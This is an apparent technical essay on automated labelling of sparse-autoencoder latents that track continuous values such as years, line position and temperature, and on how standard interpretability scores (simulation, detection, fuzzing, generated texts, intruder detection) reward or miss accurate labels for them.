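Five random examples from each quartile might include the Great Depression, the Suez crisis and the Moon landing, with activations that decrease the further an event is from 1945, before or after. Sampling this way avoids truncation. It also largely removes the effect of context on the ranking, because a random draw within a quartile doesn't favour texts that score slightly higher for some other reason.

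The shared topic is harder to remove. War doesn't explain a moderate response to a text about 1956, so the wider sample is evidence against the war label. But real corpora don't contain equal numbers of texts for every year. If each year from 1939 to 1945 had five times as many texts as any other, those seven years would make up 45% of the texts that activate the latent, compared with 14% in the even corpus. An explainer could easily label the latent "World War II" and treat the rest as noise. Texts chosen to separate the year from the topic, including near-miss negatives such as a passage about the Napoleonic Wars, would help more than additional random examples.

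Showing the whole range does nothing about the missing neighbours. The explainer for the 1941 latent still doesn't know that a 1945 latent exists.

Wider sampling has had mixed results. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labels based only on the top examples are often concise and specific but do not capture the whole distribution. Random sampling covers more varied contexts but sometimes misses the strongest examples. Sampling from each decile of the activations can produce labels too broad to be meaningful.

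For a bump-tuned latent, the instruction may be part of the reason. An explainer that has to find what texts about 1925, 1945 and 1965 have in common could reasonably answer "twentieth-century history", which fits all the examples but leaves out the peak at 1945. A position label describes how the examples differ and how the activation changes with that difference, so the prompt has to specify both. Such a label can be short. "Years near 1945, half strength by 1936 and 1954" has nine words and would fit even the strictest limit that van der Ben and colleagues set.

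Generating the label several times does not replace using a wider range of examples. In one experiment, van der Ben and colleagues drew ten examples at random from the 100 strongest, five times for each latent, and had the explainer start afresh each time. The labels stayed close in meaning. If a corpus contains 100 texts about 1945, every such draw for the constructed latent consists of texts about 1945, and the explainer will keep naming the war. The agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the label is adequate.

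### Animals and their attributes

An argument from early online discussions of SAEs illustrates the problem of missing neighbours with a hypothetical model that draws animals on request. The model's first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, for furriness, size, tail length and so on, and its remaining layers use only these numbers to draw the animal. An SAE trained on the later layers, over requests for many different animals, might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary perhaps one for "fat giraffe".

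Each label would be correct, and each latent's examples would support it. But the drawing layers don't represent giraffes as a separate category. Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand could make them draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. The giraffe latent in effect responds most strongly around one point in a space of fifty attributes, and it might respond weakly to a horse with a long neck. To discover neck length, a researcher would have to compare the latents for giraffes, horses and other animals, because more examples of giraffes would not reveal it.

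The standard reply is that a language model, unlike this machine, can perform an enormous number of tasks but does only a few at a time, so some of the sparsity that SAEs look for is real. A complete list of the attributes for every task would be far longer than the model's activations or any SAE's dictionary. Because its dictionary is limited, an SAE may learn fifty attributes for drawing animals instead of a thousand separate species.

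This reply is convincing about SAEs in general and gives good reason to expect that many latents mean what their labels suggest. But instances can still replace an attribute in particular cases, as they do with the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Reading the direction instead of the examples

An explainer might do better without examples, given the trouble that selecting them causes. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models from Google's open Gemma 3 family to name a latent from its decoder direction alone. This direction is inserted into the model's internal representations at one layer, over the last few tokens of a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". The model then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. Because it receives no excerpts, the method avoids ranking, cutting or rescaling them.

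The strongest examples also influence labels through the training data. Meng and colleagues trained the model on labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, and explainers had inferred those labels from top-activating texts. Before training, the largest model's answers agreed with the catalogue for at most 2.5% of latents. After training on 48,000 latents, agreement on three sets of unseen latents was 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1%. Training clearly taught the model to put a direction into words, but it learned to do so from example-based labels, so if the catalogue names year latents after events, the model learns to do the same.

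Meng and colleagues inspected 200 latents from one SAE by hand and found only 23 with both a coherent pattern and an accurate catalogue label. They therefore had another language model filter the training data by checking whether up to 12 strong examples were consistent with one another and with the label. For the constructed latent, "World War II" would easily pass this filter because it fits all of the strongest examples.

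The agreement figures can't show whether the model avoids the problem either. The judge that compares the model's answer with the catalogue accepts a broader, narrower or strongly associated concept. It would probably accept "the year 1945" as a match for "World War II". Meng and colleagues state that agreement does not establish correctness, and that their model may inherit errors from its training labels.

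A few of their cases suggest a way to partly avoid this problem. The catalogue labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's output is "forever", the word that activates the latent most strongly in every context they inspected. For another latent, the output is the prefix "gu-", which occurs in otherwise unrelated words. These are selected examples, but they show that reading the direction can give a more literal answer than summarising texts. For a year latent, a literal answer such as "1945" would at least be a value on the right axis.

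A method that reads only the decoder direction cannot recover the width of the bump. For example, the latent on a circle has activation ReLU(cos(θ − c) − 0.8). If its decoder points at the angle c, the direction gives the centre, but the width depends on the encoder's bias of −0.8. Changing the bias to −0.5 extends the active range from 37 to 60 degrees on either side of c without changing the decoder direction. A complete position label therefore requires either the encoder or measurements of the latent's activity.

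The missing neighbours may be easier to supply. Meng and colleagues also inserted two directions at once, and the model tended to combine their meanings. For example, the directions of a latent for river names and a latent for overflowing produced "river overflow". Inserting the directions of latents that peak at 1935 and 1945 would test whether the model can name the variable they share or instead names the Depression and the war.

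## Labels found on position-tuned latents in open models

Gurnee and colleagues measured the tuning curves of the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't compare those curves with labels, because neither the model nor the dictionary is public. With open models, anyone can measure a latent's tuning curve and compare it with the explainer's label in a public catalogue.

### Line position in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2

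In the T-Tech study of February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky repeated the line-break experiment on several families of open models. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. Each document filled at least ten lines, so the tuning curves average over at least 10,000 lines. A token's position is the number of characters since the last inserted break.

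The models differ widely in how well they handle wrapped text. Gemma-2-9B predicted a line break 77.9% of the time where a line should end, and Qwen3-8B did so 62.5% of the time, while no GPT-2 model exceeded 19.7%. A linear regression on the activations recovered the position with an R² of 0.868 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.791 in Llama 3.1-8B, but only 0.363 in GPT-2. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the small Pythia-410m reached 63.8% on line breaks and the larger GPT-2-XL only 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the gap comes from the training data, in particular how much wrapped text it contained.

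To find the latents involved, they took a public SAE for Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, each at the layer where the regression worked best. They computed every latent's mean activation at each position p and ranked the latents by how much that mean varies along the line:

s_j = Var_p[τ_j(p)]

This score suits bump-tuned latents better than a correlation would. A bump near the middle of the line rises and then falls, so its linear correlation with position is close to zero even if the latent marks the position precisely, but its variance is still large. However, doubling a latent's activations quadruples its score, so the ranking favours latents with large activations over sharply tuned ones.

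In Llama, the five highest-ranked latents are 2424, 72720, 73327, 126269 and 4041. Latent 126269 peaks near position 62 and falls off on both sides. In Gemma, the fifth-ranked latent, 44341, peaks near position 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents cover almost the whole line, from position 0 to 149. Tiling would produce this pattern, although GPT-2's curves are messier and concentrated towards the ends of the line, which fits its poor performance on the task.

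T-Tech also checked whether the selected latents account for the curve that the model's average activations trace along the line. Projecting those averages onto the space spanned by the latents' directions left the curve almost unchanged in its five main dimensions for Llama and Gemma, but there were visible gaps for GPT-2. The projection uses the latents' directions but not their activations, so it tests only whether the directions contain the curve. The tuning curves are better evidence that position can be read from how active each latent is.

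There is some doubt about the correct label because all the lines in the experiment have nearly the same width. A token 62 characters into a 150-character line is also 88 characters from its end, so latent 126269 could track the number of characters since the last line break, the number remaining or the fraction of the line filled. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, which helps tell such variables apart, and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate latents for the characters remaining. "About 62 characters after the last line break" is the natural position label for the Llama latent, but nobody has ruled out the alternatives.

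*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides independent evidence that line-position tuning in open models isn't just a product of the SAE. It examines Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each matched a single neuron whose tuning curve peaks at the same position and has a similar width. The neurons are part of the model itself, so at least in these cases the model has units with much the same tuning. The eighth latent had a blunter curve and no matching neuron.

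### What the public labels leave out

Sinii and Balagansky compared the tuning curves with the automated labels on Neuronpedia. They describe the labels as "often only partially aligned" with position tracking, and conclude that labels can sound plausible and still miss what the latents do. Their article shows the Neuronpedia entry for a selected latent beside the curves, so readers can compare the two. The text does not quote any labels, count how many failed or give a criterion for failure, so "often" is the two researchers' judgement from looking at the labels by eye.

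The catalogue shows how explainers produced labels in the Llama dictionary. The dashboard for latent 126579, which is in the same dictionary as 126269, draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Neuronpedia lists the latent's label as "names referenced in the text" and its explainer as GPT-4o mini. Another latent in this dictionary, 126153, has no explanation. Nobody has shown that either of these latents tracks position, so their entries only illustrate what the catalogue contains. A label such as "names referenced in the text" would look plausible beside many web excerpts, whatever activates the latent.

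The labelling method is adapted from one OpenAI published in 2023, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. For a latent that peaks 62 characters into the line, the last line break is only about 15 tokens back, so a 128-token prompt will often include it, unlike the short excerpts that cut off the start of a long line. The explainer may have all the evidence it needs, but using it would require adding up the lengths of the tokens since the break in each example and finding that the totals agree. The request for a common pattern does not suggest this calculation.

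Counting is probably the main obstacle, since explainers using this method can name some places in a text. For example, GPT-4o labeled a latent in a small Gemma model "the beginning of a new text or document", which is among the recent labels on the same Neuronpedia page. The start of a document has a visible marker, so the explainer can detect that the active tokens are next to it. Position 62 has no such marker, and the token there might be a verb in one excerpt and part of a surname in the next.

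A line-position latent could also get a more specific wrong label. Most of the web text behind the dashboards is not wrapped at a fixed width, and the latent may respond more strongly to text that is wrapped regularly. Gurnee and colleagues list source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and judicial rulings as text with line limits. If such documents supplied most of the strongest examples, an explainer could reasonably label the latent "legal rulings" or "email headers".

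### Temperature labels

The labels in Goodfire's temperature case are better. In Llama 3.1-8B, a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels correctly describe the part of the scale where the latent responds, and anyone who reads them together can work out that the variable is temperature. Neither label gives a number or the width of the range where its latent responds.

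The difference probably comes from how each variable appears in text. A passage that mentions a temperature of minus 20 degrees is usually about cold, and English has ordinary words for regions of the temperature scale, so an explainer that summarises the topic will also name a region of the scale. Line position has hardly any connection with topic, so a summary of the content can't reveal it. Years fall between these cases, because the topic of a passage gives some information about the year, but the most convenient label is often the name of an event.

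Each kind of label leads to different errors. Someone who trusts "Cold weather and its effects" may be wrong about a cool spring day, because the label doesn't indicate how far the response extends, or about a freezer, which is cold but isn't weather. Someone who trusts a topical label on a line-position latent will look for the latent in the wrong texts, expecting it to be active throughout a document on that topic and inactive elsewhere. It actually activates for part of almost every sufficiently long line.

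Goodfire gives labels only for the temperature latents at the two ends of the scale, which are also the easy cases. At the cold end, there are few colder values to show whether the response falls off again, so a latent that peaks there looks much like one whose response declines steadily towards warmer values. "Cold" would be a fair description of either. A latent that peaks at 15 degrees would be a harder test, because texts that mention mild weather tend to be mainly about something else, such as gardening or a football match, and an explainer might well name that topic instead.

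These labels bear on the claim by Bhalla and colleagues that latents inspected one at a time will yield either no meaning or a spurious one. Their paper lists this problem among known difficulties with SAEs that manifold geometry could explain, along with dictionaries that change between training runs and interventions on single latents that work poorly. The experiments in the main text measure reconstruction and patterns of activity. They do not compare labels with tuning curves or test whether people can predict activations from a label.

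The claim about labels is therefore an inference from the geometry, and the temperature case fits only a weaker version of it. Goodfire's plain-language account, by the same group, makes the more careful claim that "each label may be locally accurate, but the global structure is missing". That describes the label "Cold weather and its effects" well. The stronger claim fits the line-position latents, whose labels T-Tech found often miss the variable itself. How misleading it is to read a latent alone seems to depend on the variable at least as much as on the geometry, since dictionaries tile both temperature and line position.

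### How common the error is

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often an automated label names a category where the latent marks a position. A count would need a set of latents with measured bumps, a label for each, and a rule for judging whether the label names the variable and roughly where the latent peaks. T-Tech already has most of this, including 60 curves from the top 20 latents in each of three models. Grading the labels that exist for them would take an afternoon. The result would apply only to line position, which may be close to the worst case.

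*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* searched all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B and found 142 latents with a single peak over character count. This count is rough because the filter accepted broad peaks as well as sharp ones. The transcoders have 262,144 latents per layer, or about 8.9 million across the model, so about one latent in 63,000 passed. Even if all 142 labels were wrong, a random sample of a few hundred latents would almost certainly include none of them.

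Counting position-tuned latents understates how often someone reading labels would see one, though. Every token has a position in its line, so some latents in a line-position family are active almost all the time, with two or three active at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher who lists the latents active on a particular token, which is how most people use these labels, could see a position latent on token after token. Latents for years or temperatures would appear less often, because those come up only in some texts. But researchers have tested only a handful of the many continuous variables, and nobody knows how many latents these variables take up in total.

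Kim and colleagues came closest to a full survey of bad labels with a case study in which three interpretability researchers diagnosed all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Besides the faults already described, their scheme has "Well-Explained", for a latent whose labels match its examples, and "Noisy Activation", for one whose examples have no coherent pattern.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
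|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

None of these five categories covers labels that omit a scale, so bump-tuned latents must fall into one of them. A year latent labeled "World War II" would probably count as well explained, because the label matches the examples. A line-position latent would more likely count as noisy, because its examples share no word, topic or tone. Noise counts as a fault of the SAE in this scheme, and Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE to fix it. That would be the wrong remedy for a latent that responds in an orderly way to a variable that can't be seen in the examples. It is unknown how many of the 7,000 or so noisy latents are like this. Line-position latents may be scarce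 in this SAE, because it comes from layer 31 and T-Tech found line position easiest to recover at layer 11 of the same model.

The totals are also less reliable than they look. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about a hundred latents, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. The first expert's 731 cases of missed context, for example, were based on two hand-categorized latents. On a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with help from a language model, the experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29, although the set contains mostly difficult cases. The table supports the conclusion that a large share of latents have no obvious pattern in their examples, but it doesn't give a precise rate for any one kind of bad label.

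*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) provides a controlled measurement of a similar omission, in which labels leave out language instead of scale. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne tested latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label fully described the latent, the latent should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian.

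At the deepest layer tested, the latents failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The two scripts convert into each other letter by letter, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap between them. In a manual check of some of the latents that failed, the labels were largely accurate for the latents' strongest examples. As with the war label on a year latent, the fault appears only on inputs the explainer wasn't given.

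These rates don't carry over to continuous variables. Each one counts pairs of a latent and a sentence, and a single latent can succeed on one sentence and fail on another, so they are not rates of wrong labels. Karne also warns that the selection of latents favours English and Russian, which makes the gap to Serbian an upper bound. The study does establish that labels in current use can fit a latent's top examples but misdescribe the range of inputs it responds to, and that this happens often enough to measure.

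Other catalogue labels fail for reasons that have nothing to do with scales. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a model trained to write better labels, describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as responding to web development instructions. Texts generated from that label did not activate the latent, while texts generated from the new model's label, which names the Dart programming language and some of its core objects, activated it strongly. Another catalogue label described third-person singular verbs, but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were hand-picked to show the new method at its best, but they suggest that some labels on line-position latents might also be poor for ordinary reasons, which makes those labels weaker evidence of a problem specific to position. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison group of latents from the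 same dictionaries with no position tuning, and T-Tech didn't report one.

The age of the explainers is another reason for caution. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so some of the labels that T-Tech judged may reflect the limits of an old, cheap explainer more than those of the method. A newer model might notice that the active tokens all come at a similar distance from a line break. However, Karne found nearly the same gap between the Serbian scripts with labels from Claude Sonnet as with labels from Gemini Flash Lite, a cheaper model and Neuronpedia's default, which is some evidence that a better explainer may not help much. Neither explainer had seen examples that would reveal that gap, though. For a latent that peaks 62 characters into a line, the prompt may already contain the evidence, so a better explainer could help more there. Nobody seems to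 have tested this by relabelling T-Tech's latents with a newer model.

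## What the standard scores reward on a bump-tuned latent

Most standard scores measure how well a scorer can predict a latent's activity from its label. Simulation was the only established method until Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI added five more in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

Most of these scores suit bump-tuned latents badly because they depend only on whether the latent is active, while a bump-tuned latent's activation takes every value between zero and its maximum. The calculations below show how much this matters for the constructed latent that peaks at 1945 with a width of 8 years. They assume equal numbers of test texts about every year, a latent that is silent on nearly all other text, and a scorer that applies each label without mistakes.

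### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Some versions are coarser, such as the prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print, which has the scorer predict a single number per text.

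Suppose the label is "the 1940s". A scorer has no reason to predict more for 1945 than for 1941, so it predicts the same positive number for all ten years and zero for everything else. Because the latent and the predictions are both zero on almost all text, their averages are close to zero, and the correlation simplifies to

r ≈ Σ g(y) p(y) / √(Σ g(y)² · Σ p(y)²)

where g(y) is the latent's activation for the year y and p(y) is the prediction. The activations for 1940 to 1949 add up to 9.37, and the squared activations for all years add up to 14.18. With a prediction of 1 for each of the ten years, r is 9.37/√(14.18 × 10), or 0.79.

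| Label, read as a range of years | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| 1944–46 | 0.46 |
| 1939–45 | 0.64 |
| The 1940s | 0.79 |
| 1934–56 | 0.94 |
| 1921–69 | 0.76 |
| The twentieth century | 0.53 |

The best possible window, 1934–56, covers 11 years on either side of the peak and scores 0.94. A graded description with the right centre and width would score 1.0, but one with slightly wrong details can score less than the window. Giving the width as 4 or 16 years instead of 8 lowers the score to 0.89, and putting the peak five years too early or too late lowers it to 0.91.

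The more likely label for this latent, "World War II", does much worse, because a scorer would predict activity only for texts about the war. If half the texts about each year from 1939 to 1945 concern the war, the score falls from 0.64 to 0.45. A position label would score much higher, so simulation can in principle expose the error.

Whether a standard score separates a category label from a position label depends on the test texts. According to Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, the usual sample mixes the most strongly activating texts with random ones. If the strongly activating texts all concern 1945, the label "1944–46" and a position label both score 1.0, because the test contains no text from the flanks of the bump. "World War II" also scores 1.0 if those texts are all about the war.

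Researchers have sometimes scored labels on the same examples used to generate them. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini Flash sequences that activated a latent to different degrees and asked it for a label, then asked it to predict the activations on the same sequences with the values removed. Their sample at least included weaker activations, but the test couldn't show whether a label fails on kinds of text outside that sample.

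The main reason to replace simulation was cost. Scoring 100,000 latents with an open Llama model cost an estimated $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation and $588 with detection, the yes-or-no alternative. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also defend the yes-or-no question on grounds other than cost. Suppose a rule predicts a latent's average nonzero activation whenever the latent is active, and zero otherwise. They argue that this rule could capture most of the variance because latents are inactive on most text.

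This is only narrowly true for the 1945 latent. The rule amounts to a flat prediction for 1921–69, which has a correlation of 0.76 with the latent's activation and captures 58% of the variance. The other 42% comes from the shape of the bump. The same rule would capture all the variance for a latent that is equally active everywhere in its range, so the argument is much stronger for that kind of latent.

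### Detection against random text

In detection scoring, the scorer receives the label and a mixture of texts, and predicts whether each one activates the latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a text c as positive, y(c) = 1, if the latent is active on any token in it, and defines the score as the share of held-out texts for which the prediction ŷ(c) equals y(c).

Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, because a scorer can be right most of the time by always choosing the larger class. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of positives the scorer accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. The two measures agree when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives. Van der Ben and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which equals balanced accuracy when the answers are plain yes or no. A coin toss scores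 0.5 on both of these measures.

The negatives are usually random texts that don't activate the latent. This is still common; *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a mixture of true activating examples and random non-activating ones. For the 1945 latent, most random texts will be about subjects such as cooking, software or football, so the scorer can reject nearly all of them using any label that mentions a period. The score then depends almost entirely on the positives.

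The results depend heavily on how positives are chosen. Taking only activations in the top tenth of the range, above 0.9, limits the positives to texts about 1942–48, while including every year that activates the latent widens the span to 1921–1969.

| Label, read as a range of years | Positives from 1942–48 | Positives from 1921–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1944–46 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1939–45 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
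| The 1940s | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1934–56 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| The twentieth century | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With strong positives only, the label "the 1940s" gets a perfect score, although the latent also responds to 39 years outside that decade. With positives from the whole range, the same label scores little better than chance, because it covers only 10 of the 49 years the latent responds to. "Twentieth-century years" gets a perfect score in both cases, although the latent doesn't respond to 51 of those hundred years and the label doesn't indicate a peak. If one in ten of the random texts used as negatives mentioned any of those 51 years, its score would fall only to 0.95.

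Detection against random text can give a high score to a label that is too narrow if the positives activate the latent strongly, and to a label that is too broad no matter how the positives are chosen. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two checks that a score should pass, the "missing labels" test and the "extra labels" test.

A correct position label may score lower than the broad category. For example, the label "years near 1945, half strength by 1936 and 1954" doesn't give the years where the activity stops, so the scorer has to guess whether a text about 1928 counts as active. If it accepts only years of at least half strength, it finds 19 of the 49 active years, and the score is 0.69. Under the definition above, a text about 1923, with an activation of 0.02, counts as much as a text about 1945. To score well, a position label would have to include the outer limits, for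 example "active from 1921 to 1969, strongest at 1945".

This matters when researchers use the score as a filter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* keeps only latents with a detection score above 0.7 before comparing the wording of labels across groups of latents. If the positives had covered the full range, such a filter would have dropped the 1945 latent with the label "the 1940s" or the position label without limits, but kept it with the label "twentieth-century years".

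Real latents show the same dependence on the choice of positives. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tested labels on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 non-activating ones. Labels written from the top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the active ones, especially at weaker activations. For one latent, a label based on the top examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A label based on the whole distribution added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers point out that testing labels only on the most activating texts would not reveal such a difference.

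Sampling from the whole distribution did not always produce the better label. For another latent, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to one about words near prepositions and articles, which was too vague to be useful and scored 0.54. The broad label "Twentieth-century years" is more misleading, because it would raise the score while leaving out most of the information about the latent.

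The same researchers recognised the weakness of random negatives. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive texts have little in common with the active ones. Comparing against them can't reveal whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. Near-miss negatives, such as texts about 1985 for this latent, would provide the missing contrast.

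Van der Ben and colleagues also used a score called purity, which comes closer to testing a graded response. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2 by how clearly it expresses the labelled concept, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. They rank the rest by the latent's true activation and compute average precision, which is 1 if every text rated 2 ranks above every text rated 0.

For the 1945 latent, activation depends only on distance from 1945, so the years in any range centred on 1945 and inside 1921–69 rank above all other years. "1944–46" and "1934–56" therefore both have a purity of 1.0. The off-centre range 1939–45 scores 0.64, because years such as 1946 rank above years such as 1940. "The twentieth century" scores about 0.49, because the latent is silent on half of its years. Purity is thus lower for off-centre labels and for the over-broad label that passes detection, but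 it does not distinguish between centred ranges of different widths within the active range.

### Marked tokens and similar texts

Fuzzing works like detection at the token level. The scorer receives texts with delimiters around certain tokens and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some texts the marked tokens activate the latent, and in others they don't.

If the 1945 latent is active on the date itself, the correctly marked token will often be a number such as "1945" or "1951", while a wrongly marked token is more likely to be a word such as "the" or "garden". The label "numbers that give a year" would therefore score almost perfectly without mentioning any period. The version that van der Ben and colleagues define uses only activating texts, so it doesn't test the value. Every text is about a year that activates the latent, and the scorer only has to find the right word.

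A latent that responds to part of a web address shows the same effect. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues gave it a label describing links with query parameters. The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because most of the wrongly marked tokens were outside links, but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which part of the link was active. Fuzzing is good at checking what kind of token a latent responds to, which is the easy part of labeling a latent that marks a position on a scale.

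Embedding scoring ranks texts by their cosine similarity to the label, using vectors from a small embedding model rather than a language model's judgement. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random activating text is more similar to the label than a random inactive one. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents.

Embedding similarity is largely similarity of topic. A passage about a wedding in 1945 is probably closer to "weddings" than to "years near 1945", while a passage about the liberation of Paris is very close to "World War II". The embedding score would therefore tend to favour category labels wherever one topic dominates the peak. Nobody has measured this for year latents, but the result for a label about conjunctions and logical operators is consistent with it. That label scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on the embedding score, because a sentence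 that starts "Plus my potato bread" doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

Surprisal scores rely on a base language model, meaning one trained only to continue text. They compare how probable the model finds a text after reading the label with how probable it finds the same text after a dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should help more on activating texts. For any label x and dummy label x₀, the gain for a text t is

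log p(t | x) − log p(t | x₀)

and the score is again the area under the ROC curve. "World War II" would raise the probability of many words in a war text. "Years near 1945" would mainly help with the digits of the date, a few tokens among many, so the graded label starts at a disadvantage here too.

Another problem with all these methods is that the score also depends on the scorer's ability to apply the label. This hardly matters for a label like "Olympic athletes", but it may matter more than anything else for character counts. Suppose the label of latent 126269 in Llama 3.1-8B were "about 62 characters after the last line break". The scorer would have to count characters, just as the explainer would. If it couldn't count reliably, it would answer almost at random, and the label would score near 0.5 even if it were exactly right.

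### Texts generated from the label

Researchers can test a label by asking a model to write new texts that fit it, rather than to predict activations on existing text, and then running the new texts through the model under study. If the label is right, the texts should activate the latent. This method doesn't need a scorer to judge texts.

*SAEExplainer* uses this as a training signal. An explainer model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then proposes six candidate labels for each latent. A language model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of the four produces:

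s(e) = max activation over the texts written for label e

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer in a training pair. The rejected answer is normally the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower. Two rounds of training on these pairs make labels like the preferred ones more likely.

For the 1945 latent, the reward favours a label that describes the peak. Four texts written for "1945" all reach the maximum of 1.0. Suppose another candidate label is "years from 1921 to 1969", which correctly states when the latent is active, and the writer picks years at random from that range. The best of four texts then averages about 0.79. The gap is over 15%, so the more complete label would typically count as a rejected answer, and training would push the explainer away from it.

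A position label that states the peak can score as well as a category label. A writer who wants a strong response and reads "strongest at 1945, half strength by 1936 and 1954" will write about 1945 and earn the full reward. The part about 1936 and 1954 doesn't affect the score, even if it is wrong. A small effect of context can also favor a label that names a topic. With the extra 0.05 for war texts from the earlier example, "battles of 1945" scores higher than "1945".

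The published results contain signs of this narrowing. Before training, one latent's label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the latent strongly. After training, the label described ships of the Royal Navy, including their commissioning, cancellation and fate, and every text written from it activated the latent strongly. The new label is clearly more accurate at the top of the range, but this result doesn't show whether the latent also responds, more weakly, to other ships.

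The developers tested the effect by changing the number of candidates. With more candidates, the chosen labels were better at producing strong activations but worse at helping a judge recognise text that the model wrote while they amplified the latent. They describe a trade-off between maximising activation and "broad semantic fidelity", and chose six candidates as a compromise.

*SAEExplainer* reports generative accuracy, the share of ten new sentences that activate the latent above half its recorded maximum. On one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, this was 58.4% for the trained model and 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. The 1945 latent activates above half its maximum for the years 1936–54, so sentences about random years in the 1940s would all pass, as would sentences about 1945 alone. About 39% would pass if the years were drawn from 1921–69, and 19% if they were drawn from the whole twentieth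 century. The measure therefore penalises labels that are too broad but cannot penalise labels that are too narrow.

A second measure, the input score, errs in the other direction. A model uses the label to write five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. If the label is "twentieth-century years" and the model picks years at random within the century, at least one of the first five texts will contain a year between 1921 and 1969 about 97% of the time. One such text is enough for the label to pass if the second group doesn't activate the latent at all.

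Other scores amplify the latent and examine what the model then writes. The intervention score from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues measures how much more probable a scorer finds the label after reading text written under the intervention than after reading ordinary text. Because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself, they compare interventions only at equal strength, defined by how much the model's predictions change. For *SAEExplainer*'s output score, a judge reads three sets of texts, one from the amplified latent and two from random latents, and picks the set that matches the label.

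These tests are useful because they can show what a latent does to the model's output, which correlations with input text can't. But they usually use a high activation, which for the 1945 latent represents 1945. If the model responds by writing about the war, either label, "World War II" or "years near 1945", will make that text easy to pick out from the texts for two unrelated latents.

### Intruder detection

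The most direct way to keep a bad label from distorting a score is to leave the label out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Nora Belrose do this by asking a person or a language model to find the odd one out of five excerpts. Four activate the latent, all with activations from the same decile, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't. Delimiters mark the active tokens in the four excerpts and random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

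Across 56 latents in a small model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The two researchers also tried a less compute-intensive version with an embedding model in place of the judge, but its accuracy was close to chance except in the top decile.

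The method is still in use. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran 24 to 54 trials on each of 141 latents and counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time. Under a weaker rule, requiring only that the result beat chance, 61 of them would have passed.

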